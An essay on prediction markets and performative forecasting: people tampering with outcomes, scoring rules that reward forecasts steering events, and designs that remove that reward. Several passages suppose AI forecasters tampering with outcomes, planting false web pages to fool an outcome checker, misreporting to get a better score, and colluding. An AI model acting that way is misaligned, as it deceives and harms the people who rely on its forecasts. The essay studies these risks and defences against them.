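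### Pressure on reporters and disputes over wording

Sometimes the record of an event is a reporter's article. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem without injuring anyone. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel, and the question's rules did not count intercepted missiles. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) reports that people who stood to lose money asked Fabian to change his article.

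The first emails were fairly polite. Then somebody circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change his report. A man calling himself Haim wrote that his group would lose $900,000 and would spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian. Fabian refused to change the report and published an account of the threats.

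Whether this missile counted depended on the facts and on the rule about interceptions, but other questions leave more room for argument. *Why Prediction Markets Need Trust and Safety Professionals* (Ferentinos, Borsky and Guillory, 2026) gives the example of a contract on whether someone will be "out as President" by a certain date, which doesn't make clear whether death counts. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of resignation or removal and a 3% chance of death can't tell whether to report 5% or 8%.

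When people dispute what a question meant, somebody has to decide. On Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, the site decides, and Metaculus can also leave the question unscored. Disputed questions have a weakness of essay grading that outcomes seemed to avoid, because people with a stake in the result can try to persuade the judge, sometimes with forged evidence. Leaving the question unscored makes it harder to argue for a win, but it also gives a forecaster who is about to score badly a reason to create confusion, since an unscored question can't lower an average.

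### When tampering pays

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1 if the recorded answer is "yes". Tampering would raise the chance of that answer by d and would cost c, including the expected punishment. Tampering pays on average if the gain, N × d, is greater than c. The question is therefore safe only if

c > N × d

for everybody who is able to tamper with it.

The winning bet on 15 April was worth about $21,500, and heating the sensor would have raised its chance of success from about 0.6% to near certainty. A hairdryer costs almost nothing, so the main deterrent would have been the risk of punishment. Ta Nea reports that French law allows up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine for this offence. If someone considers getting caught as bad as losing $300,000, tampering for this gain is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 7%.

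In the Bitcoin contract, pushing the Bitcoin price costs whatever the trader loses when the price falls back. A trader who buys $1 million of Bitcoin and sells it for 0.02% less loses $200, plus fees. If they hold 5,000 contracts and the push raises the chance of winning from 1% to 34%, their expected payout rises by $1,650. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds would have to move the price six times as far to change the result as much.

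When forecasters are rewarded by score, their gain from tampering depends on the scoring formula. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which tampering removes if it makes either outcome certain. That penalty is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance but only 0.0099 for one with a 1% chance, so a plain Brier score gives little reason to make unlikely events happen. Scores relative to other forecasters give much more reason. Under the simplified formula for Metaculus' peer score, someone who says 99% when the others say 1%, and then makes the event happen, gets 460 points.

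By this test, a national election is one of the safer subjects. To change the result, a forecaster would have to move many votes, and to falsify it they would have to deceive many officials and observers. Dai and colleagues say an advantage of traditional contracts, such as those on elections, is that traders can't control the outcome. But tampering is much easier if a few hundred votes will decide the result, just as it was in Bitcoin periods that were nearly tied. The gain from tampering also grows with the amount staked, so a safe question can become unsafe even if the election's protections stay the same.

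A single sensor is much easier to tamper with than the weather across a city. A bettor can't warm the whole of Paris by 5°C, but the thermometer was apparently within reach of anyone at the roadside. Heating it costs the same whether people have staked $100 or $1 million.

A small dataset can be even easier to tamper with. Suppose a question asks whether volunteers will record more than 50 sightings of a rare bird in one county this spring. The total stands at 48, and anyone with an account can add three more. Normally they would gain little by doing so, because few people bet on birds. The low betting stakes no longer protect the question if a developer puts it into a benchmark or a training run that averages scores over thousands of questions, because it then counts as much as a question about an election.

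Organisers can apply the same test before they publish a question. Ferentinos and colleagues recommend assessing how vulnerable each source is and which people, including journalists, the contract might make targets.

### Forecasters that can act on the internet

A language model that only reads stored news articles and returns a number cannot tamper with anything, but an AI agent with internet access may be able to send emails, edit a public database or place trades, sometimes with the same tools it uses for research. Writing to a hundred reporters, each with a different plausible story, might take a person several days but takes an agent very little time. The threat of prison may also deter less, because any punishment falls on the people who built or used the agent, and only if somebody can trace the act to them.

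Training can reward a model for tampering, because a reward based on the outcome is the same whether the model predicted the event or caused it. The model would have to try tampering before training could reinforce it, and late, noisy rewards would slow the reinforcement. But a capable agent might work out how to tamper from the question's rules, just as Roth and colleagues' coding agents opened the planted solution files without any training on them.

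The easiest target may be the system that looks up the outcomes. It is often a language model that reads the web, and it may trust search snippets too readily, as in Bosse and colleagues' project. An agent might fool such a system by publishing a page that says an event has happened, without changing the event or the official record.

Developers can give the forecaster read-only access, settle questions using a source it can't edit, and leave out questions whose outcomes it could influence. They can also train it on past events, which it can't change, although the answers may then leak to it.

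Nobody has reported, in any of these cases, that an AI system altered an outcome to suit its own forecast. Software probably placed many of the late Bitcoin orders, because they were timed so precisely, but a program that its owner wrote to push the price did not discover the trick by itself. The lack of reports is only slightly reassuring, because Polymarket's public records identify accounts but not the people or programs behind them. An AI agent that tampered with an outcome could look like any other anonymous winner.

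## Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton told a story about a sound bank that failed because of a rumour. Depositors heard that it was about to collapse, so they withdrew their money, and the withdrawals brought it down. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nobody had to tamper with the bank or its accounts to make the prediction come true.

As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same clear road, which then jams. Some US school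 districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and each student they help to graduate makes the forecast look worse.

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied such cases under the name "performative prediction", in which announcing a prediction changes the probability of the predicted event.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after somebody publishes the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. Simon's argument uses a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't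 be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be more than 1. Since f is continuous, its graph has no breaks and must meet the diagonal somewhere, which gives a fixed point.

There can be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a run on a bank, where

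f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of the three would be correct if the newspaper printed it, so honesty doesn't determine which one to print. The depositors would presumably prefer 10%, but if the newspaper prints 90%, each of them is still safer withdrawing than ignoring the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a predicted fall in share prices, which gives every shareholder a reason to sell.

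A forecaster that keeps correcting itself will usually end up at one of these points, and its first forecast determines which. If the newspaper prints 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. If it then prints 47.6%, the chance falls again, and the forecasts slide towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb towards 90%. Developers do something similar when they retrain a model on data collected since its release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that retraining is sure to settle only under certain conditions, including that people don't react too strongly. If every driver obeys the navigation app, it may recommend a different road each day and never settle.

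### Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

The Brier score rewards honest reports only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose instead that investors read a trusted forecast of whether a start-up will raise its next round of funding. After a report of p, the chance that it succeeds is a + bp. Here a is the chance after a forecast of zero, and b measures how strongly the forecast influences investors. The expected Brier loss is

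(a + bp)(1 − p)² + (1 − a − bp)p² = (1 − 2b)p² + (b − 2a)p + a

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the only fixed point is 50%.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest report has the worst expected score. The expected loss is still the event's own uncertainty plus the square of the misreport, but the report now changes the uncertainty too. A report of 100% reduces the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, and the misreport adds only 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering a loss learning and steering. This forecaster gains by steering events towards certainty, and it also misreports. Reports of 0% and 100% score equally well, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer that the company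 gets its money.

In the bank example, the best report under the Brier score is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054. Honest reports of 10% or 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore report 100%, even though doing so makes a run more likely.

Forecasts that influence the outcome less give forecasters less reason to misreport. If b is above 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%. If b is below 0.5, the best report p may still be at one of those extremes, but otherwise it differs from the true chance by b(p − 0.5). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the honest report is 22.2%. The best-scoring report is 18.75%, which makes the true chance 21.9%. Misreporting improves the forecaster's expected score by only about 0.001.

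Self-defeating forecasts can also give a forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose that warnings of an outbreak lead people to take precautions, so that a = 0.9 and b = −0.6. Then the honest forecast is 56.3%. The best-scoring forecast is 54.5%, which makes people slightly less careful and raises the chance of an outbreak to 57.3%.

### What a different scoring rule can achieve

Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome of a yes/no question. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, there is some way a forecast could influence the outcome such that exactly one report is honest but a dishonest report scores better.

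On yes/no questions, if a designer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence, they can keep the best report as close to the truth as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper rule that does this for any permitted error, but its penalties are very uneven. If b can be as high as 0.6 and the permitted error is one percentage point, the rule penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. For half a percentage point, the ratio is about 22,000. They prove that any rule this accurate has penalties that become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks, and they warn that a model trained with such a rule might forecast much worse in the range where errors are penalized lightly. The rule also favours some fixed points over others. In the bank example, it would favour either the lowest, 10%, or the highest, 90%.

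With three or more possible answers, even this is impossible. For any proper scoring rule, some pattern of limited influence makes every best-scoring report wrong by more than a certain amount. When the influence is weak, that amount grows at least in proportion to it. Many real questions have three or more possible answers, including the Good Judgment Open question that divides Tesla's 2026 deliveries into ranges.

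Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible answers under the Brier score. They drew 1,000 patterns of influence at random, and 948 of the runs finished in time. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities, which is like moving seven percentage points from one answer to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was more than 0.138, or about ten points. The patterns were not based on a real audience, and most forecasts probably have far less influence, so these results show how large the errors can get when a forecast strongly influences the outcome.

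### Why the outcomes don't reveal it

Suppose the newspaper prints 90% for a hundred banks like the one in the example, and about 90 of them suffer a run. Its forecasts are well calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.09, and readers will conclude that it knew which banks were weak. To prove them wrong, somebody would have to know how many of the banks would have suffered a run after a forecast of 10%, which nobody has observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, because the data that a model helps to produce never contradict it.

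A forecaster who influences outcomes can even appear to have knowledge they lack. Suppose a forecaster can't tell one start-up from another and tosses a coin to decide whether to say 0% or 100%. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, 20% of the start-ups given 0% and 80% of those given 100% raise their money. The discrimination part of the forecaster's Brier score is then 0.09, the same as for the truthful weather forecaster who said 80% or 20%. A calibration check would show that the forecasts of 100% came true only 80% of the time, but a well-informed forecaster who is a little overconfident could produce the same result.

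Doctors often use forecasts to help decide who gets treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for the patients most likely to do so. Patients with fast-growing tumours are the least likely to survive that long, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

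An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's grades. Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 30% of those with fast-growing tumours do. The table includes the AUC, a measure of discrimination that is common in medicine. The AUC is the probability that the model forecasts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

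| | Before the hospital uses the model | After | After retraining on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

One in five patients with fast-growing tumours now dies within six months because of the policy. The AUC improves. The Brier score stays the same until the model is retrained, and then it improves too.

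Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, the AUC can't fall if the treatment helps everyone and the hospital reserves it for people with good forecasts. In their simulations, models could harm patients while keeping or improving their AUC, even when the treatment effects were not extreme. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They did not count any real patients harmed in this way.

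Calibration is a better warning sign. In the example, the model forecasts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that makes no difference. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and retraining the model removes the warning, because the new forecast of 30% is correct as long as the hospital withholds the treatment.

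A hospital that looked only at a model's AUC might also make the opposite mistake and abandon a model that was saving lives. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some caregivers chosen at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

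Intensive care has a similar problem with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might exclude patients who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improves enough to save these patients, nobody will find out, because none of them receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even when a forecast doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still appears to confirm the forecast, even though the withdrawal changed how the patient died.

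### Would a trained model use its influence?

A model may never learn to make the best-scoring report, and researchers disagree about how likely it is to learn this. If a model trains on elections from 2025 that are already over, its forecasts can't change the results. A model that reports honestly therefore gets the same rewards as one that would steer events if it could, so training doesn't push models towards steering.

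In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for the effects of its published forecasts. Developers would also have to avoid less obvious feedback, such as choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after release. A predictor could cause the kind of harm that Bengio and colleagues consider only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training signal leads to them.

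Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is small only if such predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them by accident, two conditions the researchers argue for but don't measure. Their argument leaves out harms that a single mistaken forecast could cause, which may include a bank run. When a published forecast would have several fixed points, software outside the predictor would choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

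Hubinger and colleagues agree that training on past events doesn't teach a model to account for its own influence, but they add that it doesn't teach the model to ignore it either. Both behaviors fit the data equally well, and nobody knows which one will appear once people act on the model's forecasts. The training data probably also contain people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, which the model could imitate. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that searches for forecasts that will still be correct after publication and selects the one that leads to the most predictable future. That future may not be a good one, because people are easier to predict if they are dead.

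In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honesty. An honest model and a steering model both have to estimate the probabilities, but the steering model also has to work out which report would score best. This extra work brings no benefit during training, so training may favor the simpler, honest approach. They still think a model that ignores its influence altogether is unlikely to arise by default.

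A developer can also introduce steering after training by building a system that drafts several forecasts, predicts how readers will react to each, and publishes the one with the best expected score. In the start-up example, this system would publish 0% or 100%, even if its underlying model had learned only from past events and estimated every probability honestly. The argument from past events also fails for models that train on live questions, as in *FutureWorld*, if anyone acts on the forecasts before the answers are known.

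Selection between models can also favor forecasts that change what they predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on a small scale in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, giving simple learners two random numbers to predict. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its current error, almost never made these higher guesses. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often did make the higher guesses. They were still selected for accuracy, but this now favored learners whose earlier guesses had made their later predictions easier.

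The same selection had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic. The selected recommenders became accurate sooner and also changed readers' interests faster and further. But selection isn't the only cause. In a game where each choice affected the next reward, Krueger and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method that was supposed to consider only the current reward. In three of five runs, it kept giving up reward now for more reward later, even without selection between learners.

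Developers routinely compare versions of a model and keep the one that forecasts best. If nobody acts on the forecasts being compared, no version can win by influencing the outcomes. This is probably true of most benchmark questions today. The risk would be greater if a company sold forecasts to banks or governments and kept the model with the best record among those customers.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model distorts its forecasts in order to influence events. The nearest evidence comes from toy problems. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that, in a model that already behaved this way, removing the incentive reduced the behaviour more slowly and less completely than making forecasters compete. A simple first test on language models would be to tell a model that an event's chance will be 20% plus 0.6 times its forecast, say that the forecast will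 be graded by Brier score, and see whether the model honestly answers 50% or goes to one of the extremes. Its answer would show whether it can find the dishonest report and is willing to give it, but not whether it would do so unprompted in real use.

### When many people ask the same few systems

A forecaster with a small share of the audience has little influence on the outcome. Suppose that b is 0.6 when every investor relies on the same forecast, and shrinks in proportion to the forecaster's share of the audience. A forecaster with 1% of the audience then has a b of 0.006, and its best-scoring report is within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. This protection disappears if most of the audience consults one system, or several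 that give the same answer.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to measure how similar their answers were. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

That figure probably overstates the similarity. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters predicted fair coin tosses, and their forecasts varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though they shared no bias. Better evidence of similarity is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models are also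 old, and some had probably seen some of the answers in training.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents based on the same model traded with each other on 50 questions. They were right and wrong on the same questions so often that the ten together were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

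It is less clear whether people already follow the models. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no significant effect remained after he accounted for the crowd's movement towards the correct answers. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced and more accurate than these models were, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Depositors deciding whether their bank is safe might defer much more readily.

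Similar systems can also react to each other. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each build a forecaster that ignores its own influence, and both ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each system predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other's. If one publishes a number that won't come true once people react, the other's best prediction is a different number. The two can agree only at a fixed point, a forecast that comes true after people react to it. Together they therefore search for a self-fulfilling forecast, even though neither is trying to steer the price, and nobody has chosen which one they will find. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

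## Scoring designs that remove the reward for influence

Proper scores can reward a forecaster for making events easier to predict, and Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a new scoring formula can do little to prevent this. Other designs hide the scored forecasts from readers, ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, score forecasters against each other, or replace the score with fixed pay and audits.

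### Hiding the forecasts that count

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It works like this:

1. The system makes its forecast.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability such as 1%, to hide the forecast from everybody.
3. If the forecast is hidden, an automatic grader waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.
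4. Otherwise people read the forecast, and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens.

Only hidden forecasts are rewarded, and they have no readers to influence. The system therefore does best by reporting its honest probability that the event will happen if nobody reads the forecast. The draw that decides which forecasts are hidden comes after the system makes its forecast, and the system can't predict the result, so it has to treat every question as one that may count.

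In the start-up example, a published forecast of p makes the chance of success 20% plus 0.6 times p. Suppose the chance is 35% if investors see no forecast. The oracle then forecasts 35%, and has no incentive to forecast 0% or 100%. But once investors read the forecast, the chance rises to 41%. Readers have to remember that 35% is the chance of success if investors don't see the forecast.

For warnings, a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it is more useful than one that accounts for its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. A health ministry, for example, wants to know how bad an outbreak would get without a warning, so that it can act. The paper also describes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the system's model of the world. People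 then see every forecast, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 made-up companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from cases where the forecast stayed hidden, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. For a company that would have made 6, publishing the network's forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Across all 26 companies, a network that has learned the hidden cases perfectly has a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 on published forecasts.

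The main drawback is lost data. At a hiding rate of 1%, 100 questions yield one scored forecast on average, and 37% of the time they yield none. In the earlier example, a tester needs 660 outcomes to detect a Brier advantage of 0.01, which would take 66,000 questions at this rate. A higher rate produces more scores but withholds more answers from the people who asked. Some questions also need extra work to score. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

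The design also fails if people can get a forecast from another system when the first one's is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* extends the objection to groups that build their own oracles for the stock market. If two groups each hide 1% of their forecasts independently, the public can still read one group's forecast 99% of the time that the other's is hidden. Both are hidden for only one question in 10,000. Each system therefore learns to predict a market that is reacting to its rival's forecasts, so the two can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, as in the semiconductor example. The groups could avoid this by using the same random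 draw to decide when to hide their forecasts, but competing banks would have to agree to it.

### A forecast for each action

When a forecast affects the world through a single decision, the forecaster can instead predict the result of each option. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can be correct for these patients, because a forecast of 90% brings extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, and a forecast of 20% brings none, which leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care.

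A conditional forecast avoids the contradiction. "90% without extra care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the hospital decides. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The list of actions therefore has to be detailed enough to cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. For example, if a professor asks how much they will enjoy each restaurant without saying what they will order, the forecast can still influence their choice of dish. The method hardly fits a public forecast of a bank run, because the run consists of separate decisions by thousands of depositors.

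Conditional forecasts create a new way to cheat. Suppose the hospital always takes the option that looks better. An honest forecaster forecasts 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, so the hospital gives the care and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16. If it instead forecasts 90% without the care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.09. The false 95% is never tested, because no patient gets the care.

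In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that symmetric scoring rules cannot solve this problem. Under a symmetric rule, a correct forecast of a death earns as much as an equally confident and correct forecast of a survival. If a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that a single forecaster reports honestly on the best action and that the decision maker takes it. Under any symmetric proper rule, the forecaster can gain by giving a falsely low forecast for a good option whose result is harder to predict.

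Occasional random choice restores honesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, have the decision maker give every action some chance and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If action a has probability π(a) and its forecast has an expected score of S(a), the forecaster expects

Σ π(a) × S(a)/π(a) = Σ S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the decision maker had tried every action and scored every forecast. Steering the choice no longer changes that expected total. In the hospital example, the honest report now has an expected penalty of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and falsely reporting 95% raises it by 0.56.

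To keep the forecaster honest this way, the hospital has to withhold the extra care from some patients at random. If it withholds the care from 5% of patients, 3.5 more in every 100 die. Withholding it from 1% reduces that to 0.7 but makes the scores very noisy, because each of those rare cases counts 100 times. If a patient without the extra care survives after a forecast of a 90% chance of death, the penalty is 81, as much as the forecaster expects in total from about 500 patients who get the care. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can set the probability of each option after seeing the forecasts, but the forecaster has to believe that no option's probability will be zero. Few forecasters would believe that of a hospital, or of a government choosing whether to start a war.

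Boeken and colleagues confirm that ordinary proper scores fail in general even when the outcome depends only on the action, and they describe two other repairs. One rewards the forecaster according to how much the decision maker values the result, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose the hospital gives 1 point if the patient survives and up to 0.5 for accuracy. The honest forecaster expects 1.22 points and the dishonest one 0.56, so the hospital can always follow the forecast. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, which is 0.7 here. The hospital must also be able to express what it wants as a number. This is easy for survival, but a government would struggle to do it for a war or a tax reform.

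Their other repair removes the event's own uncertainty from the Brier score, because that is the part that makes steering profitable. With several outcomes for the same action, an organiser can estimate what remains, the squared error of the forecast. If a share s of n patients die after a forecast of q, the estimate is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the squared difference between q and the true chance, however predictable the deaths are. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken, which a hospital can supply and a single election can't. It gives the forecaster no reason to steer outcomes, but it also doesn't penalize one who steers them out of carelessness or hostility. If the hospital withholds the extra care and 90% of the patients die, as a dishonest forecaster predicted, the average penalty is zero, the same as for an honest forecast.

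### Scoring two forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by adding a second forecaster. Both forecasters predict the outcome of every action. The decision maker takes the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. Each forecaster's reward is the rival's Brier score minus its own, so the two rewards add up to zero.

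If the action taken leads to the event with probability p, and the forecaster said q while the rival said r, the expected reward is

[p(1 − p) + (p − r)²] − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] = (p − r)² − (p − q)²

A choice that makes the event easier or harder to predict changes both forecasters' scores equally, so the effect cancels and neither gains from it.

Suppose both forecasters tell the hospital that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. Either one could do better by reporting its true forecast of 20%. Because that forecast is the more favourable, the hospital would give the care, and the honest forecaster would expect to gain 0.56 at the other's expense. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits fails too. If one forecaster praises a useless drug, its rival can report the drug's true effect and gain when the hospital tries it.

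Hudson's theorem covers two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can guarantee this only if it is zero-sum, apart from amounts that depend only on the rivals' reports. A developer therefore can't expect training for accuracy alone to make a system honest about actions.

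Metaculus's peer score already has the required form, but Metaculus tournaments lack the rest of the design, including a separate forecast for each action and a decision maker who chooses among the actions.

Forecasts for actions not taken may still be wrong, although the rival can exploit a large error. If the decision maker wants honest forecasts for those actions too, it can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable. With a single forecaster, it would also have to risk choosing a terrible one. For a long list of actions, the decision maker can compare one half of the list with the other and repeat, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions.

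Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a random neural network set the outcome probabilities. The decision maker usually took the action that looked best to it. The training deliberately let the forecasters learn how their reports affected the choice. Forecasters trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy over all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

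For forecasters that had already learned to steer, competition worked better than removing the incentive only when the two competing forecasts differed. Hudson made them differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. Competition against an exact copy gave about the same result as removing the incentive. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with language models or real events.

### When the two forecasters know different things, or the same wrong things

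The theorem depends heavily on the forecasters having the same knowledge. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's post about the same work, warns that the incentive to steer returns if one of them knows less. Suppose a rival knows nothing about the patients and says 50% for both options, and the hospital averages the two forecasts, which the theory also allows with two forecasters. If the informed forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses the extra care, and the forecaster expects to beat the rival by (0.2 − 0.5)², or 0.09. If it instead claims that the care would raise the chance of death to 95%, the averages become 72.5% with the care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster then expects to win by (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, because the rival's forecast is further from the truth about untreated patients than about treated ones.

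Chen and colleagues describe the same temptation in a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar power, which the market gives a two-in-three chance of making a profit, and wind power, which it gives 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-in-three chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

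Hudson suggests using two copies of one model so that both forecasters have the same knowledge. This works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. If a copy assumes the other will always give the same answer as it does, its expected reward is zero for every report, honest or not. The scoring also gives two forecasters no incentive to collude, because their combined reward is always zero. But it doesn't penalize collusion either, so if they prefer an action for some other reason, they can recommend it without lowering their combined reward.

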